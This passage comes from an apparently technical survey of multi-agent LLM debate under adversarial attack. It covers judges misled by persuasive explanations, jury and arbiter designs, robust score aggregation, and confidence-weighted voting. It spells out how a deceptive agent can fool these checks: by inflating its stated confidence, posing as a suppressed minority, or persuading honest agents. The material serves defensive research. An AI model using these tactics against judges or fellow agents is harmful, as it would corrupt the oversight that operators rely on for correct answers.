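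Even the smaller models wrote arguments that persuaded their judges to endorse false answers, often with high confidence. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, stated fairly high confidence even when it was wrong. Most of the models did worse on ordinary questions than on those designed to be tricky. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that a judge may not suspect a false answer to a plain question. They chart the error rates without giving exact numbers, so the experiment is more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating s.

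It also doesn't show how much of the error came from persuasion. The judge was never asked to choose between the two answers without arguments, and TruthfulQA's false answers are ones that models already tend to treat as true. The truthful agent also had to stay neutral, whereas an honest agent in a real debate can argue as forcefully as the adversary.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and one proposed answer, and varied only the explanation attached to the answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when there was no explanation, 29.7% when there was a plain justification and 29.9% when there was a deliberately persuasive argument. Across 41 persuasion techniques, more rhetorical explanations were no more effective. An adversary therefore gains little from an emotional style, and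 a filter for that style would miss plain justifications, which mislead judges about as often.

The explanations also made the judges accept more right answers. A plain justification cut wrongful rejections from 23.3% to 12.6%. On average, the judges became more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge that passes or fails each answer separately will therefore let more wrong answers through, but one that compares answers may be less affected, because the honest agents' explanations also raise its opinion of their answers. Cai and colleagues did not test such comparisons, but their result is a reason to make the honest agents explain themselves as fully as the adversary does.

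Knowing the answer only partly protects a judge from accepting a wrong one. The same judges answered 93.2% of a set of easy questions correctly by themselves, but rejected only 84% of wrong answers given without an explanation and 77% of those given with a persuasive one. Text-only judges have a similar weakness. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found that weak judges often accepted wrong answers accompanied by fluent reasoning. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looked high-quality misled them too.

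### Long, early and agreeable

Judges also respond to features unrelated to an argument's content. In Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, most models made the fewest confident errors when both agents wrote 90 to 120 words. With longer texts, Mistral 7B got worse again, while Phi-4 stayed fairly steady. Both agents always had the same limit, so these differences reflect how much the judge reads and are not evidence that it prefers the longer of two answers. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, do list that preference among the known faults of single judges.

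A judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which it sees the answers or arguments. Harrasse and colleagues had a single judge compare pairs of answers twice, reversing the order the second time, and it gave the same verdict in 81.7% of cases. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and climate, and its accuracy depended on whether the debater with the correct position spoke first.

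That study also compared debate with advice from a single adviser. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped sharply when the only adviser was confidently wrong, but was more stable with two opposing debaters. An honest agent that keeps arguing therefore makes the judge harder to mislead, as well as keeping the right answer available. If the adversary persuades the honest agents, the judge receives arguments for only one side.

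A judge may also agree with whatever it reads. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), two or three agents debated for five rounds and a judge chose one of their answers. Among questions on which the agents first disagreed and at least one was right, 31% to 59% still ended with a wrong answer, depending on the models and the question set. Judges that echoed an agent without reasoning for themselves tended to fail more often. Yet instructions that made the judge more or less agreeable, on an eight-step scale, hardly changed the system's accuracy, so an operator cannot count on a prompt to make the judge independent.

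These failure rates give a rough estimate of s, since they imply that the right answer won on 41% to 69% of the contested questions. That range includes the 54% needed to beat the attacked vote but is well below 86%. The estimate may be too low because some right answers had probably disappeared before the judge saw them. It may also be too low because questions that divide honest agents are harder than average, whereas an adversary makes every question contested, including the easy ones. On the other hand, nobody in these debates was trying to mislead the judge, which may make the estimate too high.

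### Making a judge harder to sway

Harrasse and colleagues remove the agents' identities from the transcript so that a judge cannot favour a well-known model or one from its own model family. This also prevents an adversary from benefiting from a good reputation, but it does not make the adversary's argument any less persuasive.

To counter position bias, the software runs the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and accepts the verdict only if both runs agree. If they disagree, the protocol needs another rule, such as a vote. The second run doubles the computation needed for judging, and it doesn't help when the judge picks the wrong answer in both orders.

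A fixed rubric is a list of criteria that the judge must apply to every answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that without one, judges shift their standards from one pair of answers to the next. Verdicts became considerably more consistent when the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for all the answers. Against an adversary, though, the choice of criteria matters more than consistency. In the rubric that Bilgin and colleagues used, factual grounding is worth 5 of the 40 points, as much as clarity or specificity, so a well-written argument that rests on a false claim could lose all 5 and still score up to 35.

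The judge can also answer the question before it reads anyone else's answer. Cai and colleagues tested this and an instruction to decide conservatively on ten judges. Answering first increased the rejection of persuasively explained wrong answers by 13%, and the conservative instruction increased it by 25%. The instruction's effect varied widely between judges, so an operator would have to test the exact judge it plans to use. One Gemma model rejected 22.7 points more of the wrong answers, while one InternVL model rejected 1 point fewer.

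If the judge chooses among the first answers, this protects c instead of s, because persuasion cannot yet have removed the right answer. In the hostile Llama-70B panel, c was at least about 44% for the first answers, and higher if the two honest agents were right on different questions. By the end of the debate it was at most 43.6%. However, a judge who sees only the first answers misses every correction the debate produces. Showing the judge both the first and the last answers would keep the corrections and the abandoned right answers, but the list would be longer and contain more wrong options.

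Tools that check claims would help most where an answer can be tested without relying on anyone's argument. A judge can run a program, substitute a solution back into an equation or look up a quotation. If such a check rejects every wrong answer, s approaches 1 and only c limits the group. Agarwal and Khanna propose outside verification when the judge is highly confident, because errors in those verdicts do the most harm, but they did not test it. Many questions, including the Supreme Court cases and medical questions used in debate experiments, have no easy check.

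### Advocates and juries

Harrasse and colleagues' system, D3, separates the argument from the agent that first gave the answer. It compares two answers and assigns each one advocates to defend it. In the faster version, three advocates per answer write their defences in parallel, and the software merges each side's defences into one. In the slower version, a single advocate per side argues over several rounds and responds to feedback. A judge scores the defences for relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, reasoning and replies to the other side. Five jurors, each in an assigned role such as a retired ethics professor or a business owner, then read the anonymous transcript and decide by majority, with the judge's scores breaking ties.

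In a debate under attack, giving both answers equally capable defenders would stop an adversary from winning just because the honest agents argued badly. But the wrong answer would also gain three skilled advocates, even if the adversary's own case was weak. Harrasse and colleagues prove that the best of several defences separates the two answers more clearly than one defence. The proof assumes that arguments for the better answer tend to score higher. If a falsehood is easier to argue for than the truth, the same reasoning implies that using several defences widens the gap in favour of the falsehood.

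On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the faster version matched human preferences in 85.1% of cases and the slower one in 86.3%, compared with 72.5% for a single judge. Most of the improvement came from the size of the jury.

| Jury | Agreement with humans | Same verdict after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| One juror | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a role | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors | 81.3% | 90.1% |
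| Five jurors with roles | 85.1% | 94.8% |

The faster version used about 3,050 tokens per comparison, compared with 850 for the single judge. With Llama-3-70B in place of GPT-4 Turbo, the gain over a single judge shrank from 12.6 points to 5.6. None of these tests included a hostile agent, and agreeing with human taste is different from finding the correct answer. On coding, mathematics and factual questions, the roles added only half a point.

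Jurors all read the same adversary's argument, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others, which weakens a jury as a defence. If their errors were independent, seven judges that each pick the right answer 70% of the time would find it by majority vote 87.4% of the time, just above the 86% needed to restore the panel of three. *SLMJury* tried every panel of three from its five best small judges, and the best panel was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge. However, its judges could see the reference answer, which left less room for improvement than in a real debate. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that agreement among leading judges comes partly from their belonging to the same model family, so a unanimous verdict from related models is weaker evidence than it looks.

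Jurors can also debate among themselves before they vote. In Hu, Tan and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025), each judge first gives a verdict alone, then reads the others' verdicts and revises its own until all agree or the rounds run out. The paper proves that this beats a vote over the first verdicts, assuming that at least one judge starts with the right understanding of the task and that the judges do not copy one another. In its experiments, debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 81.8% to 74.0% on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench. *SLMJury* found that its own debate protocol lowered the judges' accuracy in every configuration it tried. If a jury may contain an adversary, debate also gives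 that adversary a chance to persuade the other judges, which a secret vote prevents.

### Hostile evaluators and the robust average

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system designed for the case where some of the judges are adversarial. Worker agents answer the question in parallel and never read one another's answers, so no adversary can persuade them. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria: contradicted facts, invented facts, departures from the instructions, departures from the context, and faulty logic. Each evaluator sends its scores to all the others through a broadcast protocol that prevents a hostile evaluator from sending different scores to different recipients.

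Every evaluator now holds the same list of score vectors for each answer, A₁ to Aₙ, with five numbers in each. It combines them with the geometric median, the point z that minimizes the total distance to all of them:

z = the point with the smallest value of ‖z − A₁‖ + ‖z − A₂‖ + … + ‖z − Aₙ‖

The answer with the highest combined score wins. With a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If eight honest evaluators give an answer 80 points and a hostile one gives it 0, the mean drops to about 71 but the median stays at 80. A hostile evaluator gains nothing by making its score more extreme, because an evaluator's influence on the result doesn't depend on how far its score is from that result.

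According to the paper, the geometric median tolerates any minority of hostile evaluators, up to (n − 1)/2 out of n, rounded down. In the experiment, eight honest evaluators scored ten answers to one question, including one answer from a hostile worker. Jo and Park added hostile evaluators one at a time, each of whom gave the hostile worker full marks and everyone else zero. The system still chose a right answer with six hostile evaluators. With seven, it chose the hostile worker's answer, although eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest. Elsewhere, the paper gives a stricter limit, under which seven is too many.

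A bare majority of honest evaluators can fail because they disagree with each other. Seven identical hostile vectors all pull towards the same point, while eight honest evaluators who take marks off for different reasons pull in slightly different directions, so their combined force can be smaller. The guarantee limits how far a hostile minority can move a score, but whether the right answer keeps the highest score also depends on how close the competing scores are.

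In this example the hostile worker's answer was weak. To simulate an attack, Jo and Park inserted advertisements into it and changed numbers at random, and no honest evaluator gave it more than 39 points out of 100. A plausible wrong answer from an honest worker did much better, with a combined score of 83.0 against the winner's 88.2 when one evaluator was hostile. A competent adversary would write an answer like that one. In a rough test on the published scores, using the ordinary median of the evaluators' totals, that wrong answer would have won by 85 to 84 if one hostile evaluator out of the nine had given it 100 points and every other answer zero.

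On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, DecentLLMs scored 71%. Two systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents approve it scored 64% and 50%. Jo and Park simulated the leader-based systems by assuming that the leader's proposal always stood about a third or halfway down the evaluators' ranking. The result therefore shows that the evaluators' top-ranked answer was right more often than their mid-ranked ones, but not how DecentLLMs compares with a plain majority vote over the workers' answers.

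### The judge on its own

The evaluators in that experiment included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, while the workers were open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The evaluators might have scored higher by answering the questions themselves. A strong judge may look like a good defence simply because it knows the answers, so any test of a judge also needs to measure its accuracy when it answers alone.

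Bilgin and colleagues report the figures needed for the comparison. These are for MMLU, with five honest agents in each debate.

| Agents' model | One agent | Majority vote | GPT-5-mini as judge | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 55.0% | 60.0% | 68.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 90.8% |

The judge improved on the vote by more than 8 points for the weakest agents and by about 1 point or less for the other two. In every row, asking GPT-5-mini directly would have worked far better than the debate. The protocol kept the judge from using most of its ability. It could not affect the result when the agents were unanimous, it could not propose its own answer, and it was scoring the quality of arguments. When the debating agents were also GPT-5-mini, the judge added almost nothing, scoring 91.0% against the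 vote's 90.8%.

Without the control, the recovery measure can be badly misleading. Suppose an attack lowers a group's accuracy from 78.4% to 49%, and the operator adds a judge that ignores the debate and answers 80% of the questions correctly. Recovery is then (80 − 49)/(78.4 − 49), or 105%, even though the debate is no more resistant to the adversary.

A fuller test would run the same judge on the question alone, then with the agents' bare first answers, and then with their arguments. Any gain from the first condition to the second measures what the answers contribute, and the change from the second to the third shows whether the arguments inform the judge or mislead it. Running the third condition with and without an adversary measures the damage from persuasion directly. For a judge restricted to the answers shown, the debate is worth having only if c × s exceeds the judge's accuracy alone.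 In the panel of three, where c is 91%, a judge that scores 65% alone would have to pick the right answer more than 71% of the time when it is shown.

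## Overruling the majority only in selected cases

A judge that rules on every question can overturn correct majorities as well as wrong ones. A more cautious arbiter keeps the majority's answer by default and overrules it only when there is evidence that a minority is right. The arbiter can be a language model, a trained classifier or an outside check such as a program test.

### Right and wrong overrulings

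*Minority Sentinel* scores an arbiter with two measures. *Flip precision* is the share of overrulings that turn a wrong answer into a right one:

flip precision = right overrulings / all overrulings

*Net gain* is the change in the group's accuracy:

net gain = (right overrulings − wrong overrulings) / all questions

Suppose the majority is right on 74 of 100 questions. An arbiter overrules it 20 times and is right in 8 of those cases, a flip precision of 40%. If the other 12 overrulings replace right answers with wrong ones, the group's accuracy falls to 70%. A second arbiter overrules the majority only five times and is right four times. It corrects half as many answers as the first, but accuracy rises to 77%. Each wrong overruling cancels a right one when questions have two options, so flip precision must exceed 50% to raise accuracy. With more options, some overrulings replace one wrong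 answer with another, which lowers precision but does not affect accuracy.

A less precise rule for overruling the majority can improve accuracy more if it acts more often. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 answers per question from one small model and sorted them into 16 groups with one vote each. A group could pass part of its vote to groups that reasoned in a similar way. On 8,099 questions without a near-unanimous vote, one version of this rule corrected 187 wrong majority answers and overturned 39 right ones, for a precision of 82.7% and an accuracy gain of 1.83 points. Another version corrected 366 and overturned 185, for a precision of 66.4% and a gain of 2.24 points.

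### A classifier that reads the debate log

*Minority Sentinel* ran debates among three agents from different companies: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each had an assigned character, such as an auditor who resists conformity. The agents answered each of 1,754 questions independently, then debated it for two rounds. The questions came from six sets covering science, mathematics, common sense, popular misconceptions and what pronouns refer to. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them. An arbiter that overruled the majority on exactly those 175 questions would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

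The classifier uses 22 features of the debate log. Ten describe the agents' behaviour, including whether the lone agent kept its answer throughout, how often each side brought new arguments and how many endorsements each side received. Four describe the vote, including how many different answers the agents gave at first. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which grades the reasoning without access to the right answer and records, for example, whether the minority found an error in the majority's logic.

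LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, turns the features into a probability that the minority is correct. The software overrules the majority when this probability exceeds a threshold. For each question set, the experimenters chose a threshold that preserved at least 95% of correct majorities. They scored the classifier on debates that were not in its training data.

| Arbiter | Right overrulings | Wrong overrulings | Flip precision | Net gain (points) |
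|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reading the full log | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 |
| Best single feature | 7 | 3 | 70.0% | +0.23 |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 |

GPT-4o correctly sided with the minority in almost twice as many cases as the classifier, but it wrongly overruled the majority in ten times as many. The paper attributes these errors to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating agents.

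The loss of 1.37 points is probably an overestimate. The paper counts the majority as right whenever the minority was wrong. If that were true, unanimous panels would be right about 74% of the time, no more often than the majority in a split panel, which is hard to believe. Both sides were probably wrong on some questions, where overruling the majority did no harm.

The classifier did best on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where it was right all eleven times it overruled the majority and raised accuracy by 8.03 points. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, it was wrong in 7 of the 23 cases where it overruled the majority. The gains are somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters chose each threshold using the same predictions they then scored. With the best single threshold for all six sets, the classifier gained 1.08 points. With only the ten behavioural features,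 it gained 1.25 points, so most of the benefit did not depend on GPT-4o's grading.

### Auditing the point of disagreement

An arbiter can also compare the arguments themselves without reading them in full. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, cut each agent's solution into steps and merge matching steps into a tree. Where the tree splits, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. It repeats this at each later split until it reaches an answer. Training on pairs of right and wrong branches teaches the model not to favour a branch because more agents took it.

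On GSM8K, the auditor kept 97.28% of right majorities and found the right answer in 65.35% of the cases where only a minority had it. A judge that read the full solutions kept 89.60% and found 6.70%. At these rates, the auditor raises accuracy if a minority holds the right answer on more than 4% of the questions that at least one agent got right. For the judge, the threshold is 61%. The two were closer on AMC competition mathematics, where the auditor found the right answer in 81.82% of the minority cases and the judge in 72.73%. The auditor can't help when all the agents reason in the same wrong way.

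### How rarely a wrong majority corrects itself

Debates would need outside arbiters less if agents corrected wrong majorities themselves. In the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that started a round in a wrong majority ended it with the right answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and only 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Agents that started in a right majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time.

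These reversals were rare, but they had the strongest positive association with final accuracy of all the position changes the study tracked. The association grew with puzzle size. Part of it follows from the definition, since an agent that leaves a wrong majority for the right answer adds a right answer to the final count.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a right minority can grow. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees hides its own answer and states the majority's with probability c. If it does so, it comes to hold that answer itself with probability a. Agents that speak openly may reconsider when they see dissent, and γ measures how much more often this leads to the right answer than to the wrong one. When almost everyone is wrong, the number of agents holding the right answer is multiplied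 each round by

1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The right minority grows only if this factor exceeds 1, which requires

c < γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, a correct minority can grow only if agents hide their dissent less than 55% of the time. In tests with nine models, discussion helped less as the rate of hidden dissent rose above a team's threshold on three of four benchmarks. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide dissent less often, but models that reason before answering still stayed above their thresholds because they adopted the majority's answer more readily. An adversary could make it harder for a correct minority to grow by lowering γ. If agents that reconsider end up wrong more often than right, γ is negative and a correct minority cannot grow even when everyone speaks openly.

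### One round of debate removes the close votes

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how much an outside check can still correct after a debate. Seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 programs were correct, first independently and then in three rounds of debate. A full set of tests established the right answers. The outside check ran only a fifth of those tests, and its verdict replaced one model's vote.

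Replacing one vote changes the count by at most one. With seven voters, this can change the result only when the vote is 4 to 3, and Shu calls such cases *pivotal*. A 5–2 majority shrinks to 4–3 at worst and still wins. The effect on accuracy is therefore

change in accuracy = share of pivotal cases × (chance of fixing the result − chance of spoiling it)

where both chances refer to pivotal cases. If there are none, even a perfect check has no effect.

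| Stage | Unanimous votes | Pivotal votes | Results changed by the outside vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | 10 | 8 |
| After one round | 95.2% | 2 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 98.6% | 0 | 0 |
| After three rounds | 99.3% | 0 | 0 |

The table covers the 291 programs on which every model gave a readable verdict in every round. Shu replaced each of the seven votes in turn, for 2,037 trials per stage. The eight changes came from two programs, and all corrected an error. The table understates the opportunity before debate because the models' unreadable replies were concentrated on contested programs. The first vote was pivotal on 98 of the full 600 programs. The majority was right on 65.3% of these and on 85.5% of the rest.

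Debate made the panel far more unanimous but raised its accuracy only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and 16 of those votes were split, which an arbiter could have used as a sign of possible error. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 votes were unanimous.

An arbiter that can overrule any majority doesn't need pivotal votes, but it must identify which majorities are likely to be wrong. When Shu allowed the test result to overrule only narrow majorities, accuracy rose by 0.69 points before debate, but the rule never applied after debate. When the test could overrule any majority after debate, only a third of its overrulings were right and accuracy fell by 0.34 points.

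Most of the new agreement appeared even when the agents could not see each other's arguments. Asking each agent to reconsider, with no information about the others, produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity, and showing it the others' verdicts without their reasons produced 91.5%.

The panels in *Minority Sentinel*, however, were still split on 39% of questions after two rounds. Their assigned characters may have kept the agents from agreeing, or the questions may have left more room for disagreement.

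### Recording and checking the first answers

The operator should store every agent's answer before any agent sees another's, and run outside checks on those first answers. The checks should come before the agents reconsider their answers independently, because reconsidering removes most of the disagreement.

An adversary makes an early check more valuable. If seven agents each choose correctly between two options 70% of the time, independently of one another, they split 4–3 in 32% of votes. If an adversary replaces one of them, the share rises to 51%.

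First answers also preserve information that final answers lose. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) read the internal activations of models that had adopted a wrong answer from three scripted peers. In three of four models, they could clearly detect an unstated fact behind the original answer, such as the country when the question asked for its capital. The agents had therefore dropped less of their original reasoning than their agreement suggested.

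*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines early and late answers by scoring them. Every first answer earns points. In later rounds, an answer gains points when an agent keeps or adopts it and loses points when an agent abandons it. Changes after the first exchange count half as much as first answers, and later changes count even less.

Suppose two honest agents start with the right answer and the adversary persuades one of them in the first exchange. The adversary then wins a vote over the final answers two to one. Under scoring with equal weights, the right answer starts with 2 points, gains half a point from the agent that keeps it and loses half a point because the other abandons it. The wrong answer starts with 1 point and gains half a point from each of its two supporters. Both end with 2 points, so the adversary's win becomes a tie, which the software breaks at random.

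Cui and colleagues report that their system withstands attacks better than earlier debate protocols. But the rule treats a change of answer as evidence for the new answer, which is a mistake when an adversary caused the change.

### When the lone dissenter is the adversary

*Minority Sentinel* and the experiments by Sakai et al., Yang et al., Mansuri et al., Wu et al. and Shu included no deliberate adversary. In one control, Shu showed models random verdicts, and 89.5% of the resulting changes followed the random majority, but no agent argued for a chosen wrong answer. These studies therefore do not show how well an arbiter works under attack, in particular whether an adversary can pose as a suppressed minority.

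In the earlier panel of one adversary and two honest agents that are each right 70% of the time, the right answer is in the minority on 42% of questions and in the majority on 49%. When this panel splits, the minority is right 46% of the time, compared with 30% in an honest panel, so an arbiter has more to gain from overruling the majority. The next table applies the published success rates to this panel, assuming an attack would not change them.

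| Arbiter | Right minorities adopted | Right majorities kept | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 0% | 100% | 49.0% |
| *Minority Sentinel*, GPT-4o reading the log | 40.0% | 81.6% | 56.8% |
| *Minority Sentinel*, trained classifier | 22.3% | 98.2% | 57.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, auditor on GSM8K | 65.4% | 97.3% | 75.1% |

GPT-4o lowered accuracy in honest debates but would raise it here, with a flip precision of 65%, only because the minority is right more often. An arbiter's precision in honest debates therefore poorly predicts its precision under attack.

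The assumption is most doubtful when the majority is right. If both honest agents are right, an adversary can win a plain vote only by persuading one of them. With an arbiter, it can also win by persuading the arbiter to overrule them. The adversary already behaves much like a suppressed minority, since it never changes its answer and can bring a new argument in every round. The classifier uses features like these as signs that a lone agent may be right. Even among honest agents, six of the nine wrong overrulings involved a mistaken minority that behaved like a right one. Assuming the classifier still rescued 22.3% of right minorities, it would do more harm than good if the adversary fooled it on more than 19% of the questions that both honest agents got right.

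The classifier relied most on the endorsements each side receives. These are harder to fake because a lone adversary needs honest agents to supply them, but they can miss much of the adversary's influence. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds and asked each honest agent for its answer in private. Without an adversary, 0.6% of the honest agents ended with the false answer, compared with 44.8% when one agent kept asserting it. With three adversaries, honest agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. An arbiter that reads the log could therefore mistake a group that has largely accepted the false answer for one that is resisting it.

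Huang and colleagues did not test an arbiter. Researchers who test one under attack should report the arbiter's errors separately for questions where the adversary is the lone dissenter and for questions where it has joined a wrong majority. From a single average, readers could miss how often the adversary persuades the arbiter to overrule two honest agents that are right.

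## Weighting votes by confidence

An arbiter lets a minority win after reading the arguments or the debate log. A weighted vote can do the same without reading anything. Each agent's answer carries a number, its weight, and the answer with the largest total wins:

group answer = the answer a with the largest sum of wᵢ over the agents i that chose a

In a confidence-weighted vote, the answer with the largest total weight wins. With equal weights, this is a majority vote. If two agents with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 choose A and one with a weight of 1.2 chooses B, B wins by 1.2 to 0.9. An adversary with a large weight can outvote honest agents in the same way, so the defence depends on how the protocol calculates the weights and who supplies the numbers it uses.

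### The best weights for known accuracy

Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights for two-option questions in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman published the same rule in 1984. The rule assumes, as Berend and Kontorovich set out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), that the voters err independently, that both options are equally likely beforehand, and that the operator knows each voter's accuracy p. The best weight is then the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, or its log-odds:

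w = log(p / (1 − p))

To see why, suppose agents 1 and 2 choose A and agent 3 chooses B. If A is right, the chance of these votes is p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃). If B is right, it is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × p₃. The best guess is the option under which the votes are more likely, so A should win when

p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) > p₃/(1 − p₃)

Taking logarithms turns this into w₁ + w₂ > w₃, which is a weighted vote. The same steps work for any number of agents.

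*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives an example with two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong voter alone. Giving each strong voter a weight of 1/3 and each weak one 1/9 raises accuracy to 92.7%. These weights always pick the same winner as log-odds weights would. The strong voters win whenever they agree, and a majority of the weak voters breaks the tie when they disagree.

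A voter that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other option. If the operator knew that an adversary always lied, the adversary would be the most useful agent on the panel, because its reversed vote would always be right. The weight depends only on the voter's own accuracy, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes, so the operator doesn't have to recalculate it when other agents join or leave.

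### What an exaggerated claim is worth

An adversary can exploit this weighting when agents state their own p. An honest agent that is right 70% of the time, and says so, gets a weight of 0.85. An adversary that claims 99% gets 4.60, more than five such agents combined. If it claims 99.9%, it outweighs eight of them, and if it claims 100%, its weight is infinite.

Other formulas give extreme claims less weight. The protocol can use the stated confidence as the weight, so 99% counts only 1.4 times as much as 70%. Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a weight of p − 1/2, which they propose for rough estimates of accuracy. The next table compares these rules when honest agents are independently right 70% of the time and report 70% confidence, the adversary claims 99%, and no agent changes its answer.

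| Weight | Honest agent's weight | Adversary's weight | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote) | 1 | 1 | 49.0% | 65.2% | 74.4% | 80.6% |
| p | 0.70 | 0.99 | 49.0% | 65.2% | 74.4% | 80.6% |
| p − 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0% | 24.0% | 42.0% | 55.2% |
| log(p / (1 − p)) | 0.85 | 4.60 | 0% | 0% | 11.8% | 25.5% |

Log-odds weighting does worst against this adversary, although it is the best rule when voters are honest and their accuracy is known. The adversary decides the answer in panels of three and five, and in a panel of seven all six honest agents have to be right to beat it.

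Weighting votes directly by stated confidence does no more harm than a majority vote in these panels. Each panel has an even number of honest agents, so their votes either tie or favor one answer by at least two. An adversary that counts as 1.4 honest votes can therefore only break ties, which it could already do with one vote. This holds only if the honest agents are fairly confident. If they state 40% on a hard question with several options, an adversary that claims 100% counts as two and a half of them.

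An operator can guarantee a limit on an adversary's influence by keeping every agent's weight between two positive bounds, L and U. One adversary then has at most U/L times the weight of an honest agent. In a panel of three, setting U below 2L ensures that two honest agents who agree always outvote the adversary.

A narrow range also reduces what honest agents gain from weighting. In the panel of two strong and three weak voters, weighting each vote by the voter's accuracy, p, raises the panel's accuracy to 90.2%, which is about half of the possible improvement over a majority vote. Weights of p − 1/2 achieve the full improvement but give more influence to an adversary that exaggerates its confidence.

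### Where the confidence comes from

Limiting the weights matters less if the adversary can't choose its own confidence score. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) group methods for estimating an LLM's confidence by whether they use a number the model states, quantities such as token probabilities, or agreement across repeated samples. An operator can also estimate an agent's reliability from its past answers.

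| Source | Who controls it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated in words | The agent | A few tokens |
| Token probabilities | Whoever runs the agent's model | Very little, if the operator can obtain them |
| Agreement across samples | The agent, through its answers | One more answer per sample |
| Past answers | The operator, using what the agent chose to answer | Stored answers, and sometimes checked ones |

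Stated confidence is the easiest source to collect and the easiest to fake, and it is a weak signal even from honest agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where two models debated questions of cause and effect, neither model stated a confidence below 60%, so the scores had little range for separating strong answers from weak ones.

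Token probabilities show how likely the model was to write each part of its answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* uses the probability of the least likely token in the final answer and the model's uncertainty about which token to write to decide whether an agent should consult another. Elahi and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the response and subtract the same answer's score with an empty question. This removes the advantage of answers that the model tends to produce regardless of the question.

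An adversarial agent can't simply claim a high token probability if the operator runs its model, but the probabilities still depend on the agent's instructions. A model told to argue for option B may give "B" a probability near 1, even if it would otherwise have chosen A. If an outside supplier runs the model and reports the probabilities, the supplier can also falsify them.

*SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' stated confidence with a score derived from token likelihood. If the average gap is large, which suggests that agents are overstating their certainty, the system starts a debate. This makes sense for honest agents, but an adversary could exaggerate its confidence to trigger a debate and get a chance to persuade the others. When a panel is under attack, lowering the weight of the agent with the gap may be safer than starting a debate, but Verma and colleagues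 did not test this.

Repeated sampling has a similar weakness. The operator asks an agent the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as its confidence. An honest agent that gives the right answer seven times out of ten scores 70%, while an adversary that always repeats its chosen wrong answer scores 100%. Sampling each agent ten times also takes ten times as much compute as asking once.

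### Estimating reliability from past answers

If the operator has questions with known answers, it can measure each agent's accuracy on them and use that in the log-odds formula. This is risky with few questions. An agent that is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting five out of five, and the formula would then give it infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every agent's record reduces this weight to log(6/1), or 1.79.

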